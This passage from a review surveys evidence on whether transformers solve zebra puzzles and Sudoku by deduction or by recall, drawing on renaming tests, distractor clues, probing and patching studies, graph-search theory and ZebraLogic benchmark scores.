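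Most importantly, the Shah network runs a separate pass for each of up to 108 answer tokens, and each pass takes the earlier tokens as input. Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly exclude this from their model. In the network's training puzzles, at least one empty cell can always be deduced from the filled cells and at most three clues. A parallel machine could check every set of three clues at once, so if the network fills the cells in a suitable order, no single pass has to work through a long chain of deductions. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the solver-order network to fail, even on much larger puzzles of this kind.

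The limit matters more for the fixed-order network, which may have to work through a long chain before it can write its first value. But in a grid of at most 36 cells, only an experiment can show how long a chain the network can handle.

### Can next-token training teach planning?

Even if a transformer could represent a good method, training might not find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* that the usual training method can hide the need to plan ahead. They use a star-shaped graph with several arms leading out from a starting point. The network is given the connections, the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write the path from the start to the goal.

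Only the first step is difficult, because the network must look ahead to find which arm leads to the goal. After that, each point has only one next point, so the network can look it up without knowing the goal.

During training, the network always receives the correct earlier tokens, a practice called teacher forcing. Because it already has the correct first step when it predicts later ones, it quickly learns to follow the arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language. After that, only the first step can still teach the network to plan, and it may give the network too little to learn from. In testing, the network has to choose the first step itself and fails, even on new graphs from the training distribution.

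To test this explanation, the researchers trained networks without showing them the correct earlier tokens, which made the cheat impossible. Some of these networks learned the task. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this method did not work consistently, but cites its successes as further evidence against teacher forcing.

Some predictions in zebra puzzles are similarly easy. Once an attribute has values for five of six houses, the network can fill in the sixth without using the clues. A network trained with teacher forcing could learn to do this without learning how to find the other five.

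Shah and colleagues reply that their networks did learn complex reasoning from next-token prediction, without seeing the solver's full search. This shows that next-token training doesn't always prevent such learning. However, the solver's order removes the feature that makes the star graph difficult, because the network never has to make a long deduction before the easy steps. The poor Sudoku results without this order fit Bachmann and Nagarajan's concerns quite well.

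The fixed-order zebra network is a better counterexample. It was trained with teacher forcing and has to start with a cell that may be difficult, but it still solves 79% of its puzzles. This may be because zebra puzzles vary in difficulty. The first cell sometimes follows from one clue and sometimes from two, so the network can learn the easier cases first. A star graph with long arms has no easier version of the first step to learn from.

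### Renaming a famous puzzle

The most direct test for recall is to keep a puzzle's logic and change its contents. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, did this with two five-by-five puzzles whose solutions are all over the internet. One is the puzzle from *Life International*, and the other is a variant about who keeps fish, usually called Einstein's puzzle. They translated each into symbols and then back into English in several ways:

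- the same items in more uniform wording;
- new categories in place of one to five of the old ones, such as hobbies instead of drinks;
- the same categories with new items, such as azure instead of yellow.

There are three versions for each number of replaced categories and three with new items. The score is the share of correct cells, and random guessing within each category gets 20%.

On the original Einstein puzzle, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were nearly perfect. Their scores fell as more categories changed, to close to 20% when all five categories or all the items were new. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did well with up to two new categories but worse with more. On the *Life International* puzzle, only R1 still did significantly better than guessing with more than two new categories.

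R1's mistakes are the best evidence for recall. In puzzles with some new categories, it filled in the unchanged rows perfectly and made its mistakes in the changed ones. A remembered solution explains this much better than deduction does, because the clues connect the rows, so a mistake in deducing one row should have spread to others.

Beyer and Reed also created roughly 4,250 new puzzles. Open-weight models scored about as well on the renamed famous puzzles as on new ones of the same size, so renaming seems to remove the advantage of having seen the puzzle before. On new five-by-five puzzles, the best of these models, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, got 34% of cells right.

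Some of the loss after renaming may come from the wording. In the *Life International* puzzle, the green house is "immediately to the right" of the ivory house. The reworded version leaves out "immediately" and places green only "to the right of" ivory. If this means "somewhere to the right", the puzzle has more than one solution. Here is one that fits all the reworded clues:

| House | Colour | Nationality | Drink | Cigarettes | Pet |
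|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ivory | Norwegian | orange juice | Lucky Strike | fox |
| 2 | blue | Ukrainian | tea | Chesterfield | horse |
| 3 | yellow | Spanish | milk | Kools | dog |
| 4 | red | English | water | Old Gold | snails |
| 5 | green | Japanese | coffee | Parliament | zebra |

Only 13 of these 25 cells match the official answer, so a model that gave this grid would score 52%. Beyer and Reed count the looser reading as a mistake, but it is an ordinary way to read the sentence. A model can reproduce the official answer from memory when the puzzle uses the familiar names, and GPT-4o-mini scored 97% on this reworded version. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the names are new, but it is unlikely to account for the whole drop, because a model that solved the puzzle under the looser reading should still score much higher than 20%.

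Most models, however, did better on the *Life International* puzzle after it was reworded. Beyer and Reed suggest that the passive sentences in the original, such as "Coffee is drunk in the green house", may have made it harder. If so, a model can lose points because of a puzzle's grammar even when it knows the puzzle.

### Larger grids and longer chains

The new puzzles from Beyer and Reed have up to seven categories with up to seven items each, and twelve levels of clue difficulty. Across all models, accuracy correlated at −0.70 with the number of items per category, −0.22 with the number of categories and −0.17 with the difficulty level.

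The effect of the number of items looks larger than it is, because random guessing also gets worse as items are added. Guessing gets half the cells right with two items per category, but only 14% with seven. On puzzles with five categories, Llama 3.3 scored 89% with two items and 22% with seven. Its lead over guessing still fell sharply, from 39 percentage points to 8.

To test how far models could follow a chain of deductions, they also asked for the position of one item at a time in the famous puzzles, and ordered the items by the step at which a standard solution reaches them. All the models got the items in the first two steps right, even after renaming. In the renamed puzzles, accuracy fell from the third step onwards, including for the larger models.

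This is expected of models that can make only short deductions, but accuracy rose again at some later steps. Beyer and Reed attribute these peaks to lucky guesses, which are more likely when few positions are left in a row. The number of steps is therefore an imperfect measure of difficulty. They also used only one version of each kind of renaming, so a few awkward items could greatly affect the results.

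These are results for models from 2024 and early 2025, and say little about the much stronger models that have followed.

### Adding distracting clues

Kazemi and colleagues tested language models on 200 zebra puzzles with grids from five-by-five to eight-by-eight, generated with a method based on that of Shah and colleagues. They added distracting clues to all but the eight-by-eight puzzles, which were already long. To make scoring simple, they asked only for one person's position in each puzzle, so a random guess is right 20% of the time on the smallest grids and 12.5% on the largest.

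| Grid | Distracting clues | Questions | o3-mini (high effort) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | yes | 40 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 6 × 6 | yes | 36 | 58.3% | 33.3% | 30.6% | 38.9% |
| 7 × 7 | yes | 74 | 55.4% | 36.5% | 37.8% | 36.5% |
| 8 × 8 | no | 50 | 74.0% | 52.0% | 20.0% | 16.0% |

The two best models, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did better on the largest grids than on the six-by-six and seven-by-seven ones. Kazemi and colleagues take this as a hint that distracting clues confuse even strong models. They suggest the models may have seen ordinary zebra puzzles with solutions in training, but not puzzles with distracting clues.

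The evidence for this is suggestive at best. o3-mini gave 37 correct answers out of 50 in one case and 62 out of 110 in the other, a gap that would arise by chance a few times in a hundred. The other two models did much worse on the largest grids, which had no distracting clues, so size seems to have mattered more for them. Even with distracting clues, o3-mini got 90% on the five-by-five puzzles.

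No grid size appears both with and without distracting clues. Adding clues also makes the puzzle longer, so a model may have trouble keeping track of more text. To separate these effects, an experimenter could give a model the same six-by-six puzzles in three forms: unchanged, with extra true clues, and with filler text of the same length. A drop in performance only with the extra clues would suggest that the clues, rather than the added length, caused it.

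Kazemi and colleagues made each task in the benchmark harder until two reference models, both from Google's Gemini family, scored below 70%. Features that lowered these models' scores were therefore more likely to stay in, so the benchmark is a poor guide to how often distracting clues cause errors in general.

The same benchmark shows how badly a length limit can distort a score. DeepSeek R1 got 8% on the zebra puzzles, about half of what random guessing would get. Kazemi and colleagues found that most scores below chance came from models that ran out of usable output length and never gave an answer. A model that backtracks in writing would be especially likely to fail this way on a large grid, even if its method is sound.

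### When the solver makes no mistakes

*The Bicameral Model* reports a success rate of 93.2% on new puzzles from its training generator and 64.7% on ZebraLogic. The Z3 solver, not the network, solves the puzzles, so these results don't show that the network learned to reason about one kind of puzzle and had trouble applying that reasoning to another.

The system connects two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, through a trainable link between their internal activations. One copy reads the puzzle and writes the answer. The other translates the clues into a formal language, and the Z3 solver works out the solution. Training changes only the link's 21 million parameters. When the researchers trained the link without the second model and its solver, the system solved only 7.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles.

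Z3 doesn't make logical mistakes, so this control shows how far a score can fall on a shifted test for reasons other than faulty deduction. The table compares three versions of the training data for the same network design.

| Training data | Puzzles from its own generator | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|
| 19 clue types | 96.1% | 4.1% |
| Format closer to ZebraLogic's | 91.3% | 20.5% |
| 11 more clue types | 93.2% | 64.7% |

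The first version has a gap of 92 points, most of which disappears after changes to the format and the clue types. ZebraLogic numbers its houses, while the training puzzles referred to people by name. The training puzzles also lacked 11 clue types that make up about 35% of the clues in ZebraLogic, including clues that identify both people indirectly, such as "the Norwegian is directly left of the dog owner".

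The errors also mostly involve language. In 65% of the 248 failures in one run, the translating model used a name that didn't match the puzzle's list. In 24%, it ran out of space before translating all the clues, and in another 9%, its translated clues contradicted one another.

Accuracy still falls on larger grids when a solver does the reasoning. The system solved 93.5% of the three-by-three puzzles in ZebraLogic and 22.0% of the six-by-six ones. Larger puzzles have more clues to translate, and one mistranslated clue can make the answer wrong. If a network translates each clue correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it translates all 20 clues in a puzzle correctly only 36% of the time. A falling score on larger grids is therefore weak evidence about how a network reasons, unless the experimenter also measures how well it reads the clues.

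The two test sets also differ in what counts as a correct answer. ZebraLogic requires the whole grid. The system's own test set, which comes from the training generator, requires a single value in 40% of cases, several values in 30% and the whole grid in the rest. This probably raises scores on the system's own set, but that set isn't easier for every model. Without the link or the solver, Qwen3-0.6B scored 15.2% on it and 37.5% on ZebraLogic.

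### Shifted tests for the Shah network

Shah and colleagues took all their zebra test puzzles from the generator that made the training puzzles, and they report no tests on puzzles that differ systematically from the training set. Their coded clues would be an advantage in such tests because the network can't misread English, but it could still fail because a sequence is longer than usual or combines tokens in an unfamiliar way.

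The original code uses only the digits 0 to 5, so it can't represent a seven-by-seven puzzle. To test the network on larger grids than it was trained on, an experimenter would have to retrain it with some sizes left out. If the six-by-six puzzles were left out, a failure might come from the length of their answers, which have 108 tokens, compared with 90 for the next largest puzzles. The experimenter could also leave out the five-by-five puzzles in a separate run. Their answers have 75 tokens, and every digit and length would be familiar from other sizes. If the network solved these but not the six-by-six puzzles, length would be a likely reason.

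The fixed-order network can be tested on longer deductions without retraining. The solver can record how many dependent steps lead to the first cell, and accuracy can then be compared across puzzles that differ in this number but have the same size and number of clues. A steady decline in accuracy as the chain gets longer would suggest step-by-step propagation. If chain length made no difference on three-by-three grids but mattered a lot on larger ones, the network might be checking complete grids in parallel when there are few enough of them.

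A test of new clue mixes should keep all seven clue types but change how often they appear. For example, it could include very few clues that place a value at a given position. The same solver should still accept every puzzle, so that none needs a guess. If accuracy were lower than on the usual mix, even when comparing puzzles with equally long deductions, the network would probably have been relying on the usual mix.

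The generator can create irrelevant clues by adding true statements that the other clues already imply. The original generator deletes clues that its solver didn't use, so a puzzle with many irrelevant clues would be new to the network. Ordinary puzzles of the same size and length would be the control.

Renaming works differently with coded clues because every puzzle uses the same digits. The experimenter can swap the digits for two drinks throughout a puzzle, and the correct answer changes in the same way. Swaps of this kind give a three-by-three puzzle 216 versions. Reversing the row gives another version of each. "A is immediately left of B" becomes "B is immediately left of A", and the other clue types can also be reversed without adding new ones. The deductions are the same in every version, so a network that follows them should solve nearly all versions of a puzzle or nearly none. A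 network that solved some and failed others with no clear pattern would be relying on something other than the logic of the clues.

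## Looking inside the trained model

Shifted tests compare a network's answers on different puzzles, but networks that use different methods can give the same answers. Researchers can also look at the activations, the numbers each layer computes to make a prediction. If a network solves puzzles by elimination, its activations should contain something like candidate sets before it writes a value. The most detailed evidence of this comes from Sudoku, with related work on logical formulas, graphs and chess.

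### Probes and patching

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from a network's activations. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a Sudoku network keeps track of whether a 5 is possible in row 3, column 7. They run the network on several thousand puzzles, save the activations at one layer and one position in the sequence, and use a solver to label each puzzle "yes" or "no". A linear probe then learns to predict the label from a weighted sum of the activations:

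p = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are the numbers the probe learns, and σ turns the result into a probability. If the probe works on new puzzles, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, explains that a good score can mislead because a complex probe may work out the property itself. With enough layers, a probe could solve the Sudoku from a copy of the printed digits. Experimenters therefore prefer simple probes and compare them with probes trained on random labels or on an untrained network.

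Even a perfectly accurate linear probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe detects, because activations can contain information from earlier steps that no later layer uses. For example, a probe could probably detect the number of clues in a network trained on zebra puzzles, because the network tracks positions in the sequence, but that number might not affect the answer.

Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information in its activations. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies some activations from the second run into the first, and runs the remaining layers. If the output moves towards the answer for the second input, the later layers use something in the copied activations. A narrower version copies only the part that the probe reads, by changing *h* only along the direction of *w*.

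Patching can also mislead. The output may stay the same because the network has a second copy of the information elsewhere, or change because the patch disturbed something unrelated. A convincing experiment therefore needs a comparison, such as an equally large change in an irrelevant direction or a second output that the patch should not affect.

### The candidate-set test

Shah and colleagues tested whether their Sudoku network tracks the same candidate sets as their solver. For each empty cell in grids with 35, 40, 45 and so on up to 75 filled cells, they added the cell's row and column to the sequence, so that the network had to give a digit for that cell even if it would have chosen another cell. If the solver had *k* candidates for the cell, they took the *k* digits with the highest logits and calculated the share that were also in the solver's set.

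The average overlap was 93.2% with 35 cells filled, 94.8% with 50, 96.6% with 60 and 99.4% with 75. This is impressive because training gave the network no direct reason to learn candidate sets. In solver order, the network practises giving a digit only for cells that the solver can fill at that stage, but the test also covers cells that the solver can't fill yet.

But the solver supplies *k*, so the network only has to rank the digits, not separate possible ones from impossible ones. If a cell's candidates are 2 and 7, a network that ranks 2 first, 7 second and 4 third gets a perfect score, even if it gives 4 almost as much probability as 7. Predicting the correct digit also raises the score, because that digit is always one of the candidates. The table compares a network that ranks all nine digits at random with one that puts the correct digit first and ranks the other eight at random.

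| Candidates in the solver's set (*k*) | Random ranking | Correct digit first, rest random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 100% |
| 2 | 22% | 56% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 44% | 53% |

The first column of scores is *k*/9. When *k* is 1, the test measures only whether the network knows the digit. With 75 cells filled, only six are empty and many of them probably have a single candidate, so the 99.4% is weak evidence about candidate sets. The 93.2% at 35 filled cells is better evidence, because if most cells still have several candidates, the network could not score that high by guessing or by knowing only the correct digit.

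Ordinary elimination could produce this result, though. A network that crossed out only the digits already in the cell's row, column and block would match the solver wherever the solver's five other elimination strategies had removed nothing more. If those strategies had removed one extra digit in a quarter of the cells, and the network scored 75% on those cells and 100% on the rest, it would average about 94%. Scoring only the cells where the harder eliminations make a difference would test whether the network also carries them out, but Shah and colleagues don't report those cells separately.

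They also counted only puzzles that the network solved. This avoids grids with wrong digits, for which a candidate set makes little sense, but it leaves out the puzzles where the network's candidate sets are most likely to be wrong. An experimenter could include those puzzles by giving the network correct, partly filled grids from the solver.

The paper's abstract attributes the result to "linear probing", but Shah and colleagues explain in the main text that they use "probing" in a broader sense and read the logits directly. Because they train no probe, the result can't come from a probe that learned to work out the candidates itself. But the test measures only the network's output when it is forced to fill a cell. It doesn't show which layers compute the candidates or whether the network uses them when it chooses freely. They ran the test only on Sudoku, and for zebra puzzles they report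 only accuracy.

### A record of rows, columns and blocks

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* goes much further with a Sudoku network of the same size and shape. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained the network on 2.7 million solving traces that include guesses and dead ends. The format is like that of Giannoulis and colleagues, with one token per move. The network solves 97.5% of 150,000 held-out puzzles.

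They trained three sets of linear probes on the activations just after the printed digits, before the network has written anything:

- 81 probes for which digit is in each cell;
- 729 probes for whether each digit is still possible in each cell;
- 243 probes for whether each digit is already present in each row, column and block.

The first set reached at most about 80% accuracy. The second recovered the full candidate set of every cell from layers 4 to 6, and the third was perfectly accurate in the middle layers. The network therefore represents what each row, column and block contains more accurately than where the digits are.

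This makes sense given how Sudoku works. A 5 is possible in an empty cell if there is no 5 in its row, column or block, so a weighted sum can get the candidates from the third kind of information. It can't get a cell's contents the same way, because the row, column and block may each contain a 5 in a different place while the cell is empty.

The directions that the candidate probes learned support this account. Suppose the direction for "5 is possible in this cell" is the sum of three equally long, unrelated directions, one each for the row, the column and the block. Two cells that share only a row would then share one of the three parts, so their directions would have a cosine similarity of 1/3 (identical directions have 1, unrelated ones 0). For cells that share a row and a block, it would be 2/3. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65, and nearly 0 for cells that share nothing.

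The record appears at layer 4. Probes trained on any layer from 4 to 7 also work on the others in that range, while probes from layers 1 to 3 don't work on later layers. The same directions still separate present digits from absent ones as the grid fills up, although the probes' cut-off points have to change because more digits are present.

### Does the Sudoku network use the record?

To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 grids and looked at the network's next move on each, such as writing a 5 in row 3, column 7. They then changed the activations before the move along three probe directions, so that the row, column and block each seemed to contain that digit already. At layer 4, the logit for the move fell from 16.8 to −7.9, and the network's top prediction changed in more than 99% of cases. About 73% of the new predictions were valid moves on the original grid, so the change didn't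 just turn the output into nonsense.

This is expected if the network uses the record, but the patch is less specific than the 99% figure makes it seem. It also changed the top prediction in 99% of cases at the earliest layer tested and in 95% at the next, before the clean record appears. The replacement values come from the step right after the network writes the 5, so in early layers they may carry traces of that token instead of information about the row. Kniazev and Fijalkow don't report the effect of an equally large change in a random direction.

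Their other interventions have better controls. Many attention heads in the middle layers focus on the digits in one part of the grid, such as columns 4 to 6. These heads lower a digit's logit for every cell in a column that already contains the digit, and raise it if the column doesn't. The researchers replaced the output of three such heads with its average over many puzzles, which removes each head's information about the particular grid. Logits for illegal moves rose by 0.9 to 1.7 in the part of the grid each head covers, and fell slightly in a comparable part it doesn't cover.

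The last layer's sub-network contains 91 neurons (single units) that each detect when one particular cell has only one candidate left. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and ten have two. Suppose a cell's row contains 1, 2 and 3, its column 4, 5 and 6, and its block 7 and 8. The middle layers lower the logits of those eight digits for the cell, leaving 9 with the highest logit. The cell's neuron then raises the logits of all nine digits there by about the same amount. 9 remains the highest in the cell, and writing it there now has a higher logit than moves elsewhere on the grid.

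To check this, the researchers used 1,000 grids with two such cells and disabled the neurons for the cell the network was about to fill. The probability of the correct move in that cell fell by 59 percentage points, while the logit of the correct move in the other cell rose slightly. A general disruption would probably have lowered both.

For cells with one candidate, this network reverses the order that Shah and colleagues describe, in which choosing a cell comes before finding its value. It ranks the digits in many cells at once, and the final neurons then select a cell that is ready to fill. In 98.8% of these cases, the correct digit already ranked first before those neurons acted, so they only had to select the cell. The Shah network can't work in exactly this way because it has to write the row and column before the digit.

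### Guessing and undoing

These findings explain a basic form of constraint propagation. The network collects the digits in each row, column and block, rules them out for the affected cells, and fills any cell that has only one candidate left. The findings don't yet explain how the network applies the solver's other simple rule, which places a digit when it has only one possible position in a row, column or block.

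Kniazev and Fijalkow also don't trace how the network decides when to guess, which cell to guess in and when to go back, though its record contains much of the information needed for these decisions.

The network's high score on traces with dead ends suggests that it can undo guesses, but how it does so is still unexplained. A head that collects every digit in a column would also collect those from abandoned guesses. The analysis of the heads uses the point just after the printed digits, before any guess, and the tests at later points group grids by how many cells are empty, not by whether a guess has just failed.

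The results also may not hold for the Shah network, despite its identical architecture. The candidate sets in this study come from rows, columns and blocks alone. Those eliminations are enough for a network that can guess, but the Shah network needs more elaborate ones. Kniazev and Fijalkow studied a single network and didn't test one trained without backtracking.

### When the constraints change with the input

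Sudoku has the same rows, columns and blocks in every puzzle, so a network can permanently assign an attention head to columns 4 to 6. In a zebra puzzle, only the rule that each value appears once is fixed, so the network has to read the other constraints from the clues before it can apply them. For example, clue 5 might link Randy to the gold house in one puzzle, and in the next there may be no clue that mentions both gold and a name.

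*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) studies a small two-layer network trained on 2-SAT problems. In 2-SAT, each condition has two parts, at least one of which must be true, such as "A is true or B is false". The network receives ten conditions on up to five variables and must decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies them all. It is right 99.76% of the time.

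In the first layer, the token for the second part of each condition attends mainly to itself and the first part, so it holds the whole condition. The second layer then tests assignments. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, and 34 neurons each respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. Any one of these neurons can push the output to "satisfiable". The network therefore searches by brute force in a single forward pass, without eliminating possibilities step by step.

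Palumbo and colleagues checked this explanation by replacing parts of the computation with what the explanation predicts. Replacing the first layer's output with standard versions of the ten conditions changed at most about 4% of answers. Doing the same for the 34 neurons changed about 1%. Their more detailed description of the neurons got at least one neuron wrong on up to 18% of formulas. A simpler description did so on up to 31%, yet changed even fewer final answers. An explanation can therefore predict a network's answers very well while being less accurate about the steps in between.

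A network trained on zebra puzzles could likewise test whole grids on a three-by-three puzzle but not on a six-by-six one, so success on both sizes wouldn't mean it solves them the same way.

### How far a network can search through a graph

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) studies how many steps of a long deduction a network can take in a single pass, using graphs made of points and one-way connections. The network receives the connections, a start and a goal, and must name the next point on a path to the goal. The paper measures difficulty by look-ahead, roughly the number of steps the network has to search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

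The network's accuracy depended heavily on its training graphs. Problems on simple random graphs usually require a look-ahead of only one or two steps. A six-layer network trained on these graphs solved 93% of problems that required four steps but only 26% of those that required five. Another network was trained on graphs with a balanced range of look-aheads, built so that shortcuts wouldn't help. It solved at least 96% of problems at every look-ahead up to 20.

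To find out how the networks did this, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and noted which changes affected the answer. They then altered the input to see what information each important weight depended on, and linked the results into a chain from the input to the prediction. For each point in the graph, the network stores a set of points reachable from it. A layer can merge two of these sets. If B is in A's set and C is in B's set, merging them adds C to the points reachable from A.

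The sets can double in size with each layer, so the distance covered can grow from one step to two, four and eight. The analysis found an unbroken chain of such merges in 92% to 99% of examples for the network trained on balanced graphs, compared with at most 5% for an untrained network. The trained network doesn't always make the largest merge available, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that it may use other methods at the same time.

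Larger graphs were much harder to learn. For each maximum graph size, the researchers trained 14 eight-layer networks with different random starting weights. The share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the maximum approached 50 points. On graphs of up to 31 points, networks with between 0.9 million and 60.4 million parameters showed no consistent relationship between their size and the amount of training they needed. Letting a network write out a depth-first search made the task easier to learn, but larger graphs remained difficult.

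Saparov and colleagues conclude that greater scale is unlikely to produce robust search under standard training, though they allow that much larger models or other training methods might succeed. Later work suggests that the training data matters. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can tell which points are connected in graphs up to 3^*L* steps across. If most training graphs fit within that limit, the network learns the general method. Graphs beyond the limit push it towards a shortcut based on how many connections each point has. When the researchers removed those graphs from the training data, standard transformers learned the exact method too.

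Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved a similar result for written depth-first search, including going back from dead ends. Two layers are enough to carry out each step, and with suitable training data, an idealised form of the usual training teaches a two-layer transformer to search graphs it hasn't seen. Further layers let it look ahead before choosing a branch. With *k* layers, where *k* is at least three, it can look ahead

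1 + 2^(*k* − 3) steps,

which is two steps for three layers and 33 for eight. The difficulty with larger graphs therefore doesn't come from a general inability of transformers to represent or learn search.

Some deductions in zebra puzzles resemble paths in a graph. If the tea drinker is immediately left of the cat owner, and the cat owner is immediately left of the red house, the tea drinker is two places left of the red house. A network could merge such clues in pairs and cover a long chain in a few layers. Other deductions need several facts at once. Ruling Randy out of position 2 requires knowing that he doesn't drink orange juice and that the person in position 2 does. Kasif's proof that propagation can be hard to speed up relies on rules with two conditions, so the doubling found in graphs may not extend to zebra puzzles.

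### Look-ahead in chess

Some evidence comes from a chess network that wasn't trained for research on search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network that suggests moves in the engine Leela Chess Zero. They switched off the engine's external search, so each move came from a single forward pass, and chose difficult puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't.

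A probe could identify the player's next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a randomly initialised network. Patching showed that this information affects the choice of first move. Replacing the activations on the square where the later move ends lowered the odds of the correct first move by an amount that would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching most other squares had much smaller effects.

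Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search because they didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found evidence that the network considers alternatives and can process positions up to seven moves ahead.

A network can also compute the right answer in a middle layer and then output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of chess puzzles where a middle layer ranked the correct move first but the final output ranked a safer-looking move above it. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles. When the researchers adjusted the activations to counter the preference for safe play, the network solved 71.7% of them. A wrong value in a zebra puzzle might likewise come from a late layer overriding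 a correct deduction, and probes at several layers could detect this.

### How to examine a zebra network

Researchers should first check whether a zebra network collects each clue's information in one place, as the 2-SAT network does. Probes at the end of each clue could read its type and the two values it links. They would have to work wherever the clue appears in the list, because zebra puzzles have no fixed clue order.

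The next probes would look for candidate sets, which need careful labelling because they change with each deduction. In the puzzle about Ali, Rose and Randy, position 1 starts with three possible colours. Clue 2 rules out indigo by itself, but ruling out gold requires both clue 5 and the fact that Rose is in position 1. An experimenter could train separate probes for the candidates left after one deduction, after two, and so on. If early layers encode "gold or silver" and later ones only "silver", the network is probably propagating constraints step by step. If the answer appears without the intermediate sets, the network may be comparing whole grids, especially when the grid is small.

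Patching then requires two puzzles that differ in as little as possible. Changing the name in clue 4, so that Ali instead of Randy doesn't drink orange juice, gives another puzzle with exactly one solution:

| Position | Original puzzle | With clue 4 changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rose, silver, beer | Rose, silver, beer |
| 2 | Ali, indigo, orange juice | Randy, gold, orange juice |
| 3 | Randy, gold, coffee | Ali, indigo, coffee |

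In coded form, the two puzzles have the same length and differ by one digit. Copying the activations for clue 4 from the second run into the first should swap the names and colours between positions 2 and 3. The drinks and everything in position 1 should stay the same, which provides a control within the puzzle.

A narrower patch could test whether the network uses the names to work out the colours. The experimenter would ask for the colour in position 3 before the network has written any values, and change only the activations that represent who can be in positions 2 and 3. If the colour changes from gold to indigo, the network is using the names. If it stays gold even though the same patch changes the names the network gives, the network probably works out the colours separately.

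The fixed-order network suits this test better because its training included puzzles whose first cell was hard to work out. The experimenter can renumber the attributes so that colour comes first and reverse the row so that position 3 becomes position 1. This produces an ordinary puzzle whose first answer is the colour in question. A solver-order network would rarely have had to output such a difficult value so early during training, so its failure could reflect unfamiliar input.

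Studying guesses would require a network trained on zebra traces that contain them. In the puzzle about the cat, the dog and the fox, guessing that the dog is in house 1 forces both the cat and the fox into house 2. Probes should show those restrictions after the guess. After the network writes that it has reached a dead end, the probes should show the cat and the fox with their earlier candidate houses again, and house 1 ruled out for the dog. If they still show only house 2 for the cat, a patch that restores its other candidates could show whether the leftover restriction affects the next guess.

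## Scoring general language models on zebra puzzles

A general language model can attempt a zebra puzzle without special training because it can read the clues in English, but its score is harder to interpret than that of a small network trained on puzzles. Shah and colleagues' network gets coded clues, so it can't misread a sentence, and the researchers know every puzzle it trained on. Developers of general models seldom disclose their training data in that much detail. The small network also writes at most 108 tokens, all of them part of the answer, while a general model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning first. A general model's low score can therefore come from misreading a clue or running out of tokens as well as from bad deduction, and a high score may partly reflect similar puzzles in its training data.

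### The ZebraLogic test

ZebraLogic has 40 puzzles for each of 25 sizes, from two houses with two attributes to six houses with six attributes. Lin and colleagues' prompt starts with one worked example, in which three people have different names and drinks. The example gives a short explanation and then the solution in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The model has to give its own reasoning and solution in the same format. A puzzle counts as solved only if every cell in the solution grid is right.

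The overall score depends on the mix of puzzle sizes. Small puzzles, with fewer than 1,000 possible grids, make up 32% of the test, medium ones 28%, and large and extra-large ones 20% each. A model that solved every small and medium puzzle but no larger ones would score 60%.

Lin and colleagues also report cell accuracy, which for OpenAI's o1 is 78.7%, lower than its puzzle accuracy of 81.0%. That would be impossible if they had averaged the cell accuracies of the 1,000 puzzles, so they presumably pooled the cells from all the puzzles. Extra-large puzzles then carry much more weight, because they contain 36% of the cells.

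### Results from early 2025

The table shows the puzzle accuracy of some of the models Lin and colleagues tested. The first three are reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

| Model | All | Small | Medium | Large | Extra-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81.0% | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7% | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| o1-preview | 71.4% | 98.1% | 88.2% | 59.5% | 17.0% |
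| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 32.6% | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8% | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The comparison slightly favours o1, because Lin and colleagues ran it three times and took the best result. They ran each of the other models once, always picking the most probable token.

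Every model did worse on larger puzzles, which Lin and colleagues call the "curse of complexity". Most models struggled with puzzles that had more than about 10 million possible grids or caused more than about 20 conflicts in the Z3 solver. More parameters helped only on the easier puzzles. Llama-3.1-405B has about 50 times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B and solved twice as many small puzzles, but neither model solved any extra-large ones.

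### More attempts and longer reasoning

Lin and colleagues then gave GPT-4o more computation per puzzle by sampling 128 answers, and counted a puzzle as solved if any answer was right. This raised the score from 31.7% to 69.1%, close to o1-preview's 71.4%. The 69.1% is an upper limit, because an oracle that knows the solution picks the answer.

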